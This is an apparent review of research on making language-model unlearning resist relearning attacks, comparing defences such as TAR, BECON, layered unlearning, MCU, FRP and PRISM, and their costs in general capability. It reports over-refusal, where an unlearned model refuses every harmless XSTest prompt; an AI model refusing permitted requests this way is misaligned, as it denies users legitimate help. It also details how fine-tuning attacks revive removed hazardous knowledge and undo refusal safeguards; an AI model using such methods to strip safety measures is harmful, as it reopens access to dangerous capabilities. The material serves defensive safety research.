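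The effect on general ability was measured in a different use of BECON, protecting the refusals of Llama-2-7B. The MMLU score fell only from 45.7% to 45.1%, but accuracy on ARC, a set of school science questions, fell from 76.3% to 71.7%, and on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, from 59.0% to 55.3%.

In the same experiments, BECON's protection weakened with further training. After five passes through harmful examples, 1% of the model's answers were harmful, rising to 27% after 20 passes and 50% after 50. Raising the learning rate fivefold had a similar effect. At that rate, 34% of the BECON model's answers were harmful, compared with 10% for RepNoise. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that BECON slows harmful fine-tuning but does not prevent it.

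A plateau has another weakness in principle, because the theory assumes plain gradient descent, in which a small gradient means a small step. AdamW, the optimiser used in these attacks, divides each weight's gradient by its recent typical size, so steps stay about the same length even if all gradients are a thousand times smaller. To stop such an attacker, the gradient would have to point the wrong way or vary erratically.

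### A suppressor that later training removes

Another explanation is that the facts stay in place and unlearning adds a mechanism that suppresses them whenever the subject comes up. Qian, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025), in *Layered Unlearning for Adversarial Relearning*, call this mechanism an *inhibitor*. If one inhibitor covers the whole forget set, training on any part of the set removes it, and all the facts return at once. This would explain why Deeb and Roger's attacker could recover facts by training on other, unrelated facts.

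Qian and colleagues tried to make the model build several inhibitors. They divided the forget set into parts, called folds, and ran an ordinary unlearning method in stages:

| Stage | Unlearn | Keep |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B, C and general text |
| 2 | A and B | C and general text |
| 3 | A, B and C | General text |

In stage 1 the model has to suppress A without suppressing B or C, so it needs an inhibitor specific to A. The later stages can add broader ones. An attacker who retrains on C then removes only the inhibitor that covers C, and the earlier ones should keep A suppressed. An attacker who retrains on A removes every inhibitor, because they all cover A, so B and C should return too.

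This happened in a toy problem, where a simple classifier learned to recognise clusters of points and then had to forget two groups, A and B. After ordinary unlearning, retraining on B raised accuracy on A from 2% to 93%. After layered unlearning, accuracy on A reached only 30%, though retraining on A still brought B back to 96%. In a tiny language model with a vocabulary of three tokens, the barrier worked in both directions, which is more than the theory required. Retraining on either group brought the other back to 76% or more after ordinary unlearning, but only to 51% or 53% after layered unlearning.

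Qian and colleagues then used Zephyr-7B, with forget sets from WMDP, MMLU and a collection of historical dates. They attacked with every combination of folds except the full set, which makes six attacks for three folds. Layered RMU showed the one-way barrier again. With SimNPO, a simplified form of NPO, the improvement was smaller and more even in the two directions. They accepted any unlearned model whose accuracy on the retain set dropped by no more than 10%, so the method may reduce general ability a good deal.

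The barrier's strength also depended partly on the form of the attacker's training text. Most of the attacks used multiple-choice questions. When the attacker trained on plain text about the same facts instead, recovery rose by 5 points on average for ordinary RMU, and by 10 points for layered RMU in the direction the barrier was supposed to block. Some protection remained, but anyone who tested a layered model only with question-based attacks would overestimate that protection.

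A more serious problem for a developer who wants to publish a model is that the method protects fold A only from an attacker who has no facts from that fold. Qian and colleagues assigned facts to folds at random, so any broad collection of virology papers would contain facts from every fold. A developer could instead fill A with the rarest and most dangerous facts, which an attacker is least likely to have. That seems worth trying, but experiments with random folds can't show whether the barrier would hold between common and rare facts.

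### The strongest directions come back first

*Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* starts from a model's activations on hazardous text, which vary much more along some directions than along others. Principal component analysis finds these directions and ranks them by $\sigma$, the spread of the activations along each one. In Llama-3.1-8B, the first few directions account for most of the variation.

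The researchers measured how far unlearning moved the activations along each direction, and how much of that movement relearning reversed. Unlearning moved them mostly along the strong directions, and relearning often reversed more than 90% of that movement. The activations moved little along the weak directions, but a larger share of that movement survived relearning. The pattern was the same for several unlearning methods, including NPO and RMU.

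They also derived a formula for the share of the change that an attack of $T$ steps reverses along a direction of strength $\sigma$:

$$\text{share reversed} \approx 1 - e^{-c\,\sigma^2 T},$$

where $c$ is a constant. The number of steps needed to reverse a given share is therefore proportional to $1/\sigma^2$. Suppose that $c\sigma^2$ is 0.1 for a strong direction. Reversing 90% of the change takes 23 steps. For a direction one-tenth as strong, $c\sigma^2$ is 0.001, and the same recovery takes about 2,300 steps. After 100 steps, the attack has undone practically all of the change along the strong direction and less than 10% of it along the weak one.

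The square comes from the activation entering the calculation twice. During training, a layer's weights change in proportion to its input, and the changed weights then act on the next input, which is large along the same direction.

The derivation treats the model as approximately linear, which is reasonable only while the weights change little. It also assumes that the attacker's text varies along the same strong directions as the forget set. The researchers argue that these directions represent features that many texts share, such as topic and syntax. This might help explain why training on harmless text can revive hazardous knowledge. If syntax is an important part of the explanation, a developer might do better with a forget set that phrases each fact in many ways.

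The formula suggests forgetting along the weak directions. Minor Component Unlearning (MCU) does this by removing the strong directions $v_k$ from an activation $h$ before it computes the forget loss:

$$\mathcal{P}_\perp(h) = h - \sum_{k=0}^{K-1} \langle h, v_k\rangle\, v_k.$$

The average activation counts as one of the $K$ strong directions. If an activation is $(30, 2, 1)$ and the only strong direction is the first entry, the forget loss is computed on $(0, 2, 1)$. Changing the 30 no longer lowers the loss, so training has to change the 2 and the 1.

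MCU can modify different forget losses, including RMU's and MLP Breaking. MLP Breaking turns each MLP's output perpendicular to its original output, much as representation rerouting does. The researchers also combined MCU with Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR), an earlier method that removes the most common directions from each weight update. They tested all of these with the same held-out facts and long attack as before. Accuracy here is the average probability the model gives to the right answer.

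| Method | Cybersecurity: MMLU | Before attack | After attack | Biology: MMLU | Before attack | After attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 65.1% | 57.6% | – | 65.1% | 64.0% | – |
| RMU | 52.8% | 28.7% | 54.6% | 45.5% | 26.7% | 49.8% |
| RMU + MCU | 49.3% | 28.8% | 53.9% | 46.5% | 28.0% | 48.7% |
| MLP Breaking | 61.8% | 27.3% | 55.8% | 58.7% | 29.9% | 58.8% |
| MLP Breaking + MCU | 60.4% | 26.0% | 52.0% | 60.3% | 29.1% | 57.5% |
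| MLP Breaking + CIR | 65.0% | 20.2% | 37.2% | 64.8% | 22.1% | 29.7% |
| MLP Breaking + CIR + SAM | 65.3% | 26.2% | 28.5% | 64.9% | 25.9% | 31.4% |
| MLP Breaking + CIR + MCU | 64.7% | 25.9% | 31.6% | 64.5% | 22.8% | 26.4% |

In the last three rows, MMLU falls by less than one point, compared with about ten points for TAR, and the attack recovers only a small part of the lost accuracy in most cases. MCU accounts for a limited part of this result. On its own, it lowered the final score by one to four points. CIR lowered the score by 19 points in cybersecurity and 29 in biology, and adding MCU lowered it by a further three to six.

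SAM also did well when added to MLP Breaking with CIR. The combination beat MCU in cybersecurity and did slightly worse than CIR alone in biology. A difference of a few points may mean little, since the held-out fifth of the facts contains about 40 questions in cybersecurity and 30 in biology.

Two further experiments support the explanation more directly. The first compared versions with and without MCU that had forgotten equally well, to check that MCU's advantage did not come from a different starting score. The final cybersecurity score was 32.6% with MCU and 38.9% without it. The second removed middling or random directions instead of the strongest ones. The final cybersecurity score was then about 37%, the same as with CIR alone, so it matters which directions the loss ignores. On Gemma2-9B and Qwen3-8B, MCU also lowered the score after the attack.

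Another attack, designed for this defence, trains the model's activations to match those of the original on the known facts. It raised cybersecurity accuracy only from 25.8% to 28.7%. A real attacker who had the original model would have no reason to attack the unlearned one, but the attack's failure is more impressive because it had this extra advantage.

The attacker still had little data, with short statements covering about 160 cybersecurity questions and 115 biology questions. The formula predicts that recovery along weak directions will be slow but does not rule it out, so an attack with thousands of papers and a larger budget would be a harder test.

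### How far the weights move, and which ones

If relearning moves a model back to its original weights, a developer could make it harder by moving the unlearned model farther from those weights. Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues (2025) arrived at this idea in *From Dormant to Deleted* by studying image classifiers, which were small enough that they could also train one from scratch without the forget set as the ideal comparison.

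Siddiqui and colleagues made classifiers forget some unusual pictures of aeroplanes, which a model has to memorise because they look unlike the rest. The unlearned models then recognised about half of these pictures, as did a model that had never seen them. The researchers next fine-tuned both kinds of model on only the remaining pictures. The model that had never seen the forgotten pictures stayed at 50% on them, while many of the unlearned models rose to nearly 100%. With typical aeroplanes there was nothing to recover, because any decent classifier recognises those even without having seen them.

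The methods that resisted this attack had moved the weights far from their original values. Resistance was predicted by the straight-line distance between the two sets of weights and by their linear mode connectivity, which is whether the loss stays low along the line between them. Siddiqui and colleagues built new methods that push the weights away from the original, and these withstood relearning much better than methods that act only on the outputs or activations. They also added TAR to three starting methods, and it gave no extra protection in any of them.

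This may not carry over to language models. After moving a classifier's weights a long way, a developer can repair the damage by training on all the images the classifier isn't meant to forget. A developer unlearning virology from a language model has a retain set that is tiny compared with the pretraining data, so training on it may not restore everything that a large change to the weights destroys.

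A large distance from the original weights also doesn't show that the changes were useful, since a model with random weights is very far from the original too. *Distance Is Not Enough* (Chen, Hsieh and colleagues, 2026) argues that resistance to relearning depends on which weights move. During fine-tuning, the gradient for a weight is proportional to the input that the weight multiplies. If that input is 5 on hacking text and 0 on Wikipedia, fine-tuning on Wikipedia doesn't change the weight, so any unlearning done there survives.

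They turned this into a score, the Forget-Retain Alignment Gap (FRAG), which a developer can compute without running an attack. For a weight $W_{ij}$ whose input has typical size $x^f_j$ on the forget set and $x^r_j$ on the retain set, they define

$$F_{ij} = |W_{ij}|\,\frac{x^f_j}{x^r_j}, \qquad R_{ij} = |W_{ij}|\,\frac{x^r_j}{x^f_j},$$

$$\text{FRAG} = \cos\big(F,\, (\Delta W)^2\big) - \cos\big(R,\, (\Delta W)^2\big),$$

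where $\Delta W$ is the change that unlearning made. Take two weights of size 1 whose inputs are $(4, 2)$ on the forget set and $(2, 4)$ on the retain set. Then $F = (2, 0.5)$ and $R = (0.5, 2)$. Changing only the first weight gives a score of about $0.97 - 0.24 = 0.73$. Changing both by the same amount gives zero, however large the change.

Chen and colleagues tested both predictors on small Llama models that had unlearned facts about fictitious authors. They ranked 30 unlearned models by each predictor and by how much knowledge an attack recovered. A perfect predictor would have a rank correlation of $-1$. FRAG scored $-0.78$ and distance $-0.36$. Without the models made with their own unlearning method, FRAG scored $-0.74$ and distance only $-0.10$. Distance can miss large differences in recovery. On the smaller model, RMU and NPO moved the weights almost equally far, 0.77 and 0.75, but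 attacks recovered more than three times as much after RMU.

FRAG does not explain that pair either. RMU scored slightly higher than NPO, which should have meant less recovery. On both models, RMU had the highest average score of the four fine-tuning methods, but attacks recovered the most from it. FRAG mainly separates these methods from pruning, which sets chosen weights to zero and scores at least a hundred times as high. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that FRAG ranks the fine-tuning methods only coarsely.

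The paper's own method, Forget-Retain Pruning (FRP), sets to zero the large weights that matter most to the forget set and least to the retain set. In its test on a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, pruning was followed by fine-tuning on retain text.

| Method | WMDP cybersecurity before attack | After attack | MMLU before attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 58.3% | 58.1% | 78.8% |
| RMU | 47.9% | 55.2% | 78.2% |
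| FRP | 42.9% | 41.7% | 66.8% |

The attack recovered nothing after FRP. But the model had kept much of its hacking knowledge, scoring well above the 25% expected from guessing, and it had lost 12 points on MMLU. By design, FRP should also resist fine-tuning on retain text better than any other attack. Chen and colleagues point out that an attacker who has hacking text would make the silent inputs active again. Their experiments with fictitious authors included such attacks. Recovery after FRP was larger than with retain text alone, but smaller than after the other methods.

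### Overlapping and competing explanations

The explanations based on slopes and on strong directions are nearly the same, as the appendix on CIR in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* shows. In a layer that multiplies its input by a weight matrix, the curvature of the attacker's loss along a direction is roughly the product of a term for how strongly the inputs vary in that direction and a term for the gradients at the output. The loss therefore tends to curve sharply along strong directions. With curvature $\lambda$ and step size $\eta$, each step of relearning multiplies what is left of the unlearning by $1 - \eta\lambda$. After 50 steps, half a percent is left if $\eta\lambda$ is 0.1, and 95% is left if it is 0.001.

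SAM steers unlearning away from steep places and MCU steers it away from strong directions, and the two may often overlap. That would explain why each method improves on CIR in some tests but neither is reliably better.

BECON fits this explanation less well. Its plateau term flattens the loss, as SAM does, but its other terms deliberately increase the largest curvature, which on this explanation would speed up relearning along that direction. In an experiment where a fifth of the fine-tuning data was harmful, 23.9% of the model's answers became harmful without protection. The curvature terms alone reduced this to 20.1%, the plateau term alone to 10.4%, and both together to 3.7%. Most of the benefit came from flattening the loss, which BECON has in common with SAM. Adding the curvature terms to the plateau term still clearly helped, and the simple theory of strong directions doesn't explain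 why.

An inhibitor can also coexist with strong directions. A single mechanism that suppresses everything hazardous would shift the activations in much the same way on every hazardous text, and a shift shared by so many texts is likely to lie along a strong direction. But the theory of strong directions doesn't predict that the order of unlearning matters, so the one-way barrier in layered RMU is the best evidence for separate inhibitors. If the changes made in stage 1 turn out to lie along weaker directions than those made in stage 3, the two theories may be describing one effect.

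The main disagreement is over whether moving the weights further from the original model makes unlearning harder to reverse. It may well help when two methods change the same weights, but models unlearned with RMU and NPO can be equally far from the original and still differ greatly in how much knowledge an attack recovers. Distance may also matter differently in image classifiers and language models, since a classifier memorises a picture for different reasons than a language model stores a fact about virology.

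Few of these results have been tested independently. The one independent test of SAM found that it gave no protection with NPO but considerable protection with CIR. CIR itself also did well in that test. Chen and colleagues tested the claim about distance on language models and found only weak support for it. The favourable results for BECON, Layered Unlearning, MCU and FRP come from the teams that developed those methods. TAR's developers also reported favourable results, but Qi and colleagues got worse ones when they tested it.

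## What robustness costs in general capability

A defence that survives outside testing is still of little use if it leaves the model much less capable than the original. Part of the lost capability comes from the unlearning itself, and part from making it resist relearning. To separate the two, researchers need to score the original model, the model after ordinary unlearning, and the model after hardening against relearning on the same benchmark.

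### Counting the cost

Tamirisa and colleagues compared the original Llama-3-8B-Instruct with a version unlearned using RMU and another unlearned using TAR, which is designed to resist relearning. In the biology experiment, the original model scored 67.3% on MMLU, the RMU model 65.8% and the TAR model 54.7%. Ordinary unlearning lowered the score by 1.5 points, and making it resist relearning lowered it by another 11.1.

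Fine-tuning attacks brought the RMU model back to 64.9% on WMDP biology on average, but the TAR model only to 35.2%. TAR therefore gave 29.7 points more protection for a loss of 11.1 points in general accuracy, or 2.7 points of protection for each point lost.

| Subject | MMLU points lost to forgetting (RMU) | Further MMLU points lost with TAR | WMDP points gained after attack | Gained per point paid |
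|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 1.5 | 11.1 | 29.7 | 2.7 |
| Chemistry | 0.6 | 11.1 | 18.9 | 1.7 |
| Cybersecurity | 1.4 | 6.1 | 13.6 | 2.2 |

Chemistry has the worst rate, although TAR blocked the attacks most completely there. The attacked RMU model scored 46.0% in chemistry, only 21 points above guessing, and TAR removed 18.9 of those points. In biology the attacked model scored 39.9 points above guessing, and TAR removed about three-quarters of them. The rate in chemistry is low mainly because the model knew less chemistry to begin with. Such rates can help a developer choose between two defences for one subject, but comparing them across subjects is misleading.

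The loss is also larger than the raw points suggest, because guessing alone earns 25%. In the biology experiment, the original model scored 42.3 points above that, and TAR's full loss of 12.6 points is 30% of this margin. For comparison, Sheshadri and colleagues measured 46.4% on the whole of MMLU for Llama-2-7B-chat and 63.8% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. TAR's loss is over two-thirds of the gap between these two generations of model.

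How much of this loss is due to robustness depends on the starting point. TAR starts from Random Mapping, not RMU, and Random Mapping had already lowered the biology model's MMLU score to 59.7% before any simulated attack. From there, training against simulated attacks lowered MMLU by only 5.0 more points. It also lowered the post-attack score from 61.6% to 35.2%, or 5.3 points for each MMLU point lost. TAR can start from other safeguards, so a gentler first phase might avoid some of the loss.

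General capability also falls more steeply as protection increases. At the lower setting of the tamper-resistance weight ($\lambda_{\text{TR}} = 1$), TAR's biology model kept 62.5% on MMLU and scored 39.9% after attack. Compared with RMU, it gained 25 points of protection and lost 3.3 points of MMLU, or 7.6 points of protection for each MMLU point lost. Raising the weight to 4 added another 4.7 points of protection but lowered MMLU by another 7.8 points, or 0.6 points of protection for each MMLU point lost. The lower setting therefore provided most of TAR's protection in biology with less than a third of the MMLU loss.

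LAT can't yet be ranked against TAR on how much it reduces relearning per point of MMLU lost, although its figures look better. When Sheshadri and colleagues added LAT to RMU on Zephyr-7B, MMLU fell by 1.2 points, and the score after relearning was 7.3 points lower in biology and 4.0 lower in cybersecurity. That is a reduction of 6.1 and 3.3 points, respectively, per point of MMLU lost. But the attack trained on two passages for at most 20 steps, whereas most of the attacks on TAR ran for 500, and the biology reduction was smaller than its standard error. In a comparison by Che and colleagues that used stronger retraining, LAT gave RMU no advantage.

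The measured loss in capability also depends on the benchmark. LAT lowered the AGIEval score by 2.1 points, which cuts its rates to 3.5 and 1.9. RMU itself had already lowered that score from 39.5% to 35.8%, a loss of 3.7 points, whereas it usually lowers MMLU by about one point. Studies that report only MMLU may therefore understate the capability lost to unlearning as well as to LAT.

### Where the loss falls

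RMU lowers MMLU scores slightly, mostly in the subjects closest to the hazardous knowledge it targets. Li and colleagues published separate scores for four subjects on three models.

| Subject | Zephyr-7B | Yi-34B | Mixtral-8x7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology | 52.4% → 25.9% | 57.2% → 22.3% | 50.0% → 34.3% |
| Computer security | 65.0% → 45.0% | 84.0% → 46.0% | 80.0% → 58.0% |
| College biology | 68.1% → 63.2% | 88.9% → 84.0% | 82.6% → 81.3% |
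| College computer science | 50.0% → 49.0% | 63.0% → 57.0% | 64.0% → 67.0% |
| All of MMLU | 58.1% → 57.1% | 72.6% → 70.6% | 68.2% → 67.1% |

Yi-34B lost 38 points in computer security and all its knowledge of virology, yet its overall score fell by only two points. Zephyr-7B's virology score fell by 26.5 points, which would lower the average by less than half a point if every subject counted equally.

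The damage is fairly local. College biology scores fell by at most five points, and Zephyr-7B's score on WMDP chemistry, which was not a target of RMU, stayed at 45.8%. Some of the smaller changes are probably noise. With about 100 questions in a subject, a score has a standard error of around five points, which could explain Mixtral-8x7B's apparent improvement in computer science.

TAR's loss is different because it falls on unrelated subjects. Its MMLU figures exclude subjects close to the unlearned material, so the 11 points lost when it unlearns biology come from fields such as law and history. Any loss in introductory virology would be additional.

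RMU most harms people whose work requires knowledge closely related to the hazardous material, such as medical students and network defenders. A company that controls access can give vetted professionals the original model, but if it releases only the unlearned weights, everybody gets the same copy. A hospital could try to restore the missing virology by fine-tuning, but a defence that resists relearning is likely to hinder that too.

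### Conversation and innocent questions

MMLU scores are also a poor guide to how well a model can still converse. In the tests by Li and colleagues, Zephyr-7B scored higher on MMLU after SCRUB (51.2%) than after SSD (40.7%), but much lower on MT-Bench, a conversation benchmark scored from 1 to 10 (1.43 against 5.48). RMU lowered the MT-Bench score by at most 0.23 points on any of the three models. The TAR model that Che and colleagues tested scored only 1.2.

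Comparing scores across different base models can make a loss in conversational ability look small. The version of TAR that protects refusals lowered Llama-3-8B-Instruct's conversation score from 8.1 to 6.3. Tamirisa and colleagues regard the model's abilities as largely preserved because 6.3 is still higher than the scores of some fairly capable open models. They also list a rival method, R2D2, at 6.0, but it was applied to Zephyr-7B, which scored 7.33 in tests by Li and colleagues. If 7.33 is a fair starting point, R2D2 lost about 1.3 points, less than the 1.8 that TAR lost.

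Unlearning also makes models less accurate when ordinary users ask harmless questions that contain a word from the forget set. In the "SARS-CoV-2" test by Dang and colleagues, RMU and its two close variants lost between 19% and 30% of the original model's accuracy. Six versions of methods that act on the model's outputs, including NPO, lost between 28% and 58%.

Dang and colleagues compare this to a backdoor that the developer accidentally installed and that words common in the forget set trigger.

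Their remedy, *random noise augmentation*, adds a small random vector $\delta$ to the retain loss's target for each harmless token:

$$\left\| M_{\text{updated}}(t) - \big(M_{\text{frozen}}(t) + \delta\big) \right\|^2, \qquad \delta \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \nu I).$$

The number $\nu$ sets the noise strength. The method needs no extra passes through the model, and it also works with output-based methods. It recovered 34% of the lost accuracy for RMU, 82% for Adaptive RMU and 83% for RSV.

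The theory behind it treats a forgotten word as a random shift of the activation with variance $\eta$, and assumes that the finished model's activations on harmless text contain noise of variance $\nu$. The probability that the model shrugs off the word is then about

$$\frac{1}{2} - \frac{1}{\pi}\arctan\!\left(\sqrt{\frac{\eta}{\nu}}\cdot\frac{1}{1 + r}\right),$$

where $r$ compares how sensitive the model's loss is to its activations with and without the word. If the sensitivity is the same ($r = 1$) and the two variances are equal, the probability is 35%. With four times as much noise it rises to 42%, and it can never exceed 50%. In the experiments, more noise helped at first and then began to do harm.

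The theory's assumption may not hold. If the program draws a new $\delta$ at each step, at the same layer where it computes the loss, the noise averages out and the best activation is still the frozen model's own. The same algebra explains why a constantly changing target was useless in RSV. The benefit may therefore come from the jitter that the noise adds to training.

For RMU and its variants, the noise changed scores on eight other benchmarks by less than one point in most cases. It restores accuracy on harmless questions, but its main drawback is that the model relearns the removed knowledge faster.

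Excessive refusal is also easy to miss. In *Dual-Space Smoothness for Robust and Balanced LLM Unlearning*, Yan, Liu and Jiang (2025) present PRISM, which combines sharpness-aware minimisation with a classifier that separates harmful from harmless activations. They unlearned hazardous biology from Llama-2-7B and then tested models on XSTest, a set of prompts designed to catch models that refuse harmless requests because they sound dangerous. The original model already refused 87.8% of the prompts. The PRISM model refused all of them, as did the model hardened with NPO and sharpness-aware minimisation.

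### The ability to learn something new

People often download open weights to fine-tune them. A defence that makes all learning harder would pass a relearning test but still hinder these users. The retain loss doesn't prevent this. TAR, for example, computes its retain loss on the model before the simulated attack, so the loss helps preserve the model's current capabilities but not its ability to learn new ones.

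Li, Tao and colleagues (2026) measured the effect in *Not All Change Is Damage*. They taught Llama-3.2-3B facts about fictitious authors and removed some of those facts with gradient difference. They then trained the model to resist simulated relearning in two ways, both of which keep the attacked model close to a reference model on harmless text. In the *static* version, the reference is the model before the attack. In the *update-matched* version, it is an undefended copy with the same weight changes applied.

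For example, suppose a model gives some harmless word a probability of 40% before fine-tuning, and fine-tuning would normally raise this to 60%. After the same fine-tuning, the defended model gives the word 55%. The static version compares this with the original 40% and pushes the probability back down, which trains the model to undo ordinary learning. The update-matched version compares it with 60%, so it pushes the probability up.

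All the models then learned to sort news stories into categories.

| Model | Retained facts | Forgotten facts after relearning | News accuracy after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient difference | 89.4 | 45.4 | 82.0% |
| With static hardening | 93.1 | 23.9 | 78.9% |
| With update-matched hardening | 92.9 | 25.0 | 85.2% |

The original model reached 86.7%. By the usual measures, static hardening clearly succeeded, because the model retained more of what it should keep and relearned less of what it should forget. The drawback appeared only in the table's last column. All three models started the news task at about 61%, within a point of each other, so the difference arose during learning.

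Unlearning without hardening also impaired the model's ability to learn. After RMU alone, the same Llama model reached 79.7% on the news task, seven points below the original model.

Tamirisa and colleagues tested whether a TAR model could learn from economics texts, and it gained five points. This is reassuring, but the loss in learning ability is the difference between this gain and what the undefended model would have gained from the same texts.

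### Why the loss occurs

One explanation is that a model uses the same features for hazardous and harmless knowledge. Understanding a paper about a dangerous virus requires much of the same knowledge of biology as understanding one about a vaccine, so an update that impairs the first will often impair the second.

PRISM includes a direct test of this idea. Let $g_f$ be the gradient of the forget loss and $g_r$ the gradient of the retain loss. Before each update, PRISM removes the part of $g_f$ that lies along $g_r$:

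$$g_f^{\perp} = g_f - \frac{g_f \cdot g_r}{\|g_r\|^2}\, g_r.$$

If $g_f = (3, 4)$ and $g_r = (-1, 0)$, an ordinary forgetting step moves the weights in the direction $(-3, -4)$, which raises the retain loss. The corrected gradient is $(0, 4)$, and a small step against it leaves the retain loss unchanged.

Yan and colleagues used this correction to make a model forget the text of the Harry Potter books while keeping related knowledge. The model scored 49.6 on what it should keep with the correction and 32.6 without it, and forgetting was complete in both cases. So about 17 points of damage came from a conflict between the two gradients, which the correction avoided. But if the gradients lay along the same line, removing the overlap would leave no gradient for forgetting. How often this happens for virology or hacking isn't known, and it would largely determine how much of the loss is unavoidable.

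The retain set may be another cause, and Li and colleagues attribute the losses in virology and computer security to their use of Wikitext. But after they applied RMU to Yi-34B, activations on harmless biology and computing texts kept roughly their original norm, although the retain set contained neither kind of text. The losses seem to be limited to the topics closest to the forget set.

Improving the retain text does not always preserve general capability. When Chen and colleagues gave RMU retain text from the same field as the forget set, the model kept far more hazardous biology knowledge and also did worse on MMLU. A poor retain set is also an unlikely explanation for TAR's losses, because its retain set contained harmless biology and ordinary instructions, and its models still became worse at unrelated subjects.

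The remaining explanation for the lost capability is the training against attacks. RMU can make a model fail the WMDP questions with little loss of general capability, and the large losses occur with methods meant to make that failure permanent. Part of TAR's robustness seems to come from attacks breaking the model, and a model trained in a way that makes it break under fine-tuning may already be somewhat damaged. The results from static hardening also suggest this, because that training penalised useful learning along with relearning.

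TAR may also lose general capability because lasting erasure has to reach deeper into the network than RMU does, where more features are shared. In that case, no training objective will help much. If the loss comes from the simulated attacks instead, a different objective should reduce it.

### Is the trade-off inherent?

There is a simple argument that some loss of general capability is unavoidable. A model that understands ordinary virology and can learn from text should be able to learn hazardous virology from text too. To prevent this, a defence has to stop the model from learning some facts while leaving it able to learn very similar ones, which gets harder the more similar the facts are. Casper and colleagues suggest that methods applied after pretraining may have fundamental limits of this kind. They also say that offensive and defensive cybersecurity skills may be too closely intertwined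 to separate, which is a problem for filtering pretraining data as well.

The argument is strongest for subjects close to the one being unlearned. It gives no reason to expect that unlearning knowledge of pathogens would make a model worse at law, and several results suggest that it need not.

In the update-matched experiments, Li, Tao and colleagues varied the weight on the retain loss and repeated the relearning attack each time.

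| Retain weight | Static: relearned | Static: news accuracy | Update-matched: relearned | Update-matched: news accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 44.1 | 81.4% | 42.9 | 82.6% |
| 0.3 | 31.1 | 80.3% | 30.1 | 83.7% |
| 1 | 23.9 | 78.9% | 25.0 | 85.2% |
| 3 | 9.7 | 74.4% | 11.3 | 84.6% |

Static hardening made the model a worse learner with every gain in robustness, while update-matched hardening reduced relearning by almost as much and slightly raised news accuracy. Much of the conflict between robustness and learning therefore came from one term in the loss and was not inherent. Part of the improvement came from using short trials on news stories to choose which saved model to release. Both versions used the same trials, so this can't explain the difference between them.

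The attack in these experiments was very weak. The attacker trained on about a tenth of the forget set, or four of its 40 question-answer pairs. Raising this to 30% increased the update-matched model's score from 25.0 to 31.0 at a retain weight of 1. The benefit also depended on the unlearning method. With RMU as the base, relearning from a tenth of the pairs still raised the score from 13.7 to 52.3.

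PRISM's results are less favourable than they first appear. Yan and colleagues fine-tuned the Harry Potter model on passages from the books for up to 100 steps.

| Model | Verbatim recall | Knowledge of the books | Knowledge to keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM, before attack | 0.0 | 0.0 | 49.6 |
| PRISM, after 50 steps | 0.7 | 0.3 | 46.6 |
| PRISM, after 100 steps | 6.8 | 33.0 | 63.2 |
| NPO with SAM, after 100 steps | 15.6 | 35.4 | 60.7 |
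| Task Vector, after 100 steps | 99.2 | 34.3 | 61.2 |

Task Vector had removed almost nothing, so its scores are a rough guide to the original model's. PRISM was clearly better than its rivals at 50 steps. By 100 steps, the PRISM model scored nearly as high as the Task Vector model on knowledge of the books, though it could repeat much less of the text word for word.

The last column shows that the attack also restored knowledge PRISM was supposed to preserve, raising the score from 49.6 to 63.2. The damage to that knowledge was apparently as shallow as the forgetting. An attacker who retrains the model would reverse both, but an ordinary user who runs it as released would still have the damage.

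*Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* provides the strongest evidence against an inherent trade-off between robustness and general capability. In its biology experiment, the combination of MLP Breaking, CIR and MCU lowered MMLU by only 0.6 points, and accuracy on the unlearned material stayed near chance after the attack. The method therefore reduced general capability far less than TAR and was at least as durable. The attack was also much longer than those on PRISM, LAT or the update-matched models.

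There are two reasons for caution. The attacker had far less text than TAR's attackers, who used whole corpora of hazardous material and many different settings. And a model that had forgotten all of virology and nothing else would also lose about 0.6 points on MMLU. The overall score is good evidence that unrelated subjects were unharmed, but we can't tell from it whether closely related subjects were.

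None of the methods that preserve most general capability has yet faced the kind of outside testing that Qi and colleagues gave TAR. Casper and colleagues note that no benchmark has yet thoroughly compared all the main kinds of tamper-resistant training. On present evidence, most of TAR's loss in unrelated subjects looks avoidable, because other methods achieve substantial resistance without it. The loss in neighbouring subjects may be much harder to avoid, especially in cybersecurity, where attackers and defenders need many of the same skills.

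### What a fair report of the cost would include

Abstracts tend to be kinder than tables. The one for TAR describes it as preserving benign capabilities, and the paper then reports an average loss of 10.6 points. To let a developer judge the price of a defence, a report should give:

- MMLU and at least one more demanding benchmark for the original model, for the unlearned model before hardening, and for the hardened model. All three should come from the same base model and the same unlearning method.
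- Results at several strengths. TAR's rate in biology ranged from 7.6 points gained per point paid to 0.6, depending on where the developer stopped.
- Separate scores for the subjects closest to the forgotten one, with the number of questions, so that readers can tell a real loss from noise.
- A test of conversation, the refusal rate on harmless requests, and accuracy on ordinary questions that contain a word from the forget set.
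- The results of fine-tuning on new harmless tasks, next to those of the original model after the same fine-tuning. One of the tasks should be close to the forgotten subject, since that is where a defence is most likely to get in the way.
- The score after the most successful attack, with the text the attacker used, the number of steps, and the spread over random seeds. Two defences that each cost one point of MMLU aren't equally cheap if one faced four examples and the other faced a library of papers.

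## Keeping the knowledge out during pretraining, as a comparison

All the drawbacks described so far come from removing knowledge that a model already has. A developer who is still planning the pretraining run can instead leave hazardous text out of the data, so there is much less knowledge for a relearning attack to recover. An attacker can still teach the model the subject, but needs suitable text and, on present evidence, far more training than it takes to undo ordinary unlearning. A developer at the planning stage should probably filter the data first and use unlearning as an extra layer.

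### Filtering the training data

O'Brien and colleagues pretrained several models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens each, varying only the filter. To build the filter, they used a larger language model to extract a blocklist of 6,178 scientific terms, all rare in ordinary text, from papers in WMDP's biology forget set.

Their strong filter discarded every document that contained at least two of these terms. This removed 8.4% of the pretraining documents and 9.4% of the documents in a shorter final stage of training that used more scientific text. In a test, the blocklist caught 98% of the relevant documents, but more than half of what it flagged was harmless. A weaker version used a small classifier to recheck the flagged documents in the final stage, which reduced the share removed there to 5.0%. Every filter they built added less than 1% to the computation needed for training.

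O'Brien and colleagues also had to fix the test, because always picking the longest answer scores 46% on WMDP biology. A model can therefore score well above chance without using any knowledge of biology. They dropped 405 questions that three other models had answered correctly from the options alone. They also added a second test that hides the options and compares the probability the model assigns to each answer. Random guessing scores 25% on both tests.

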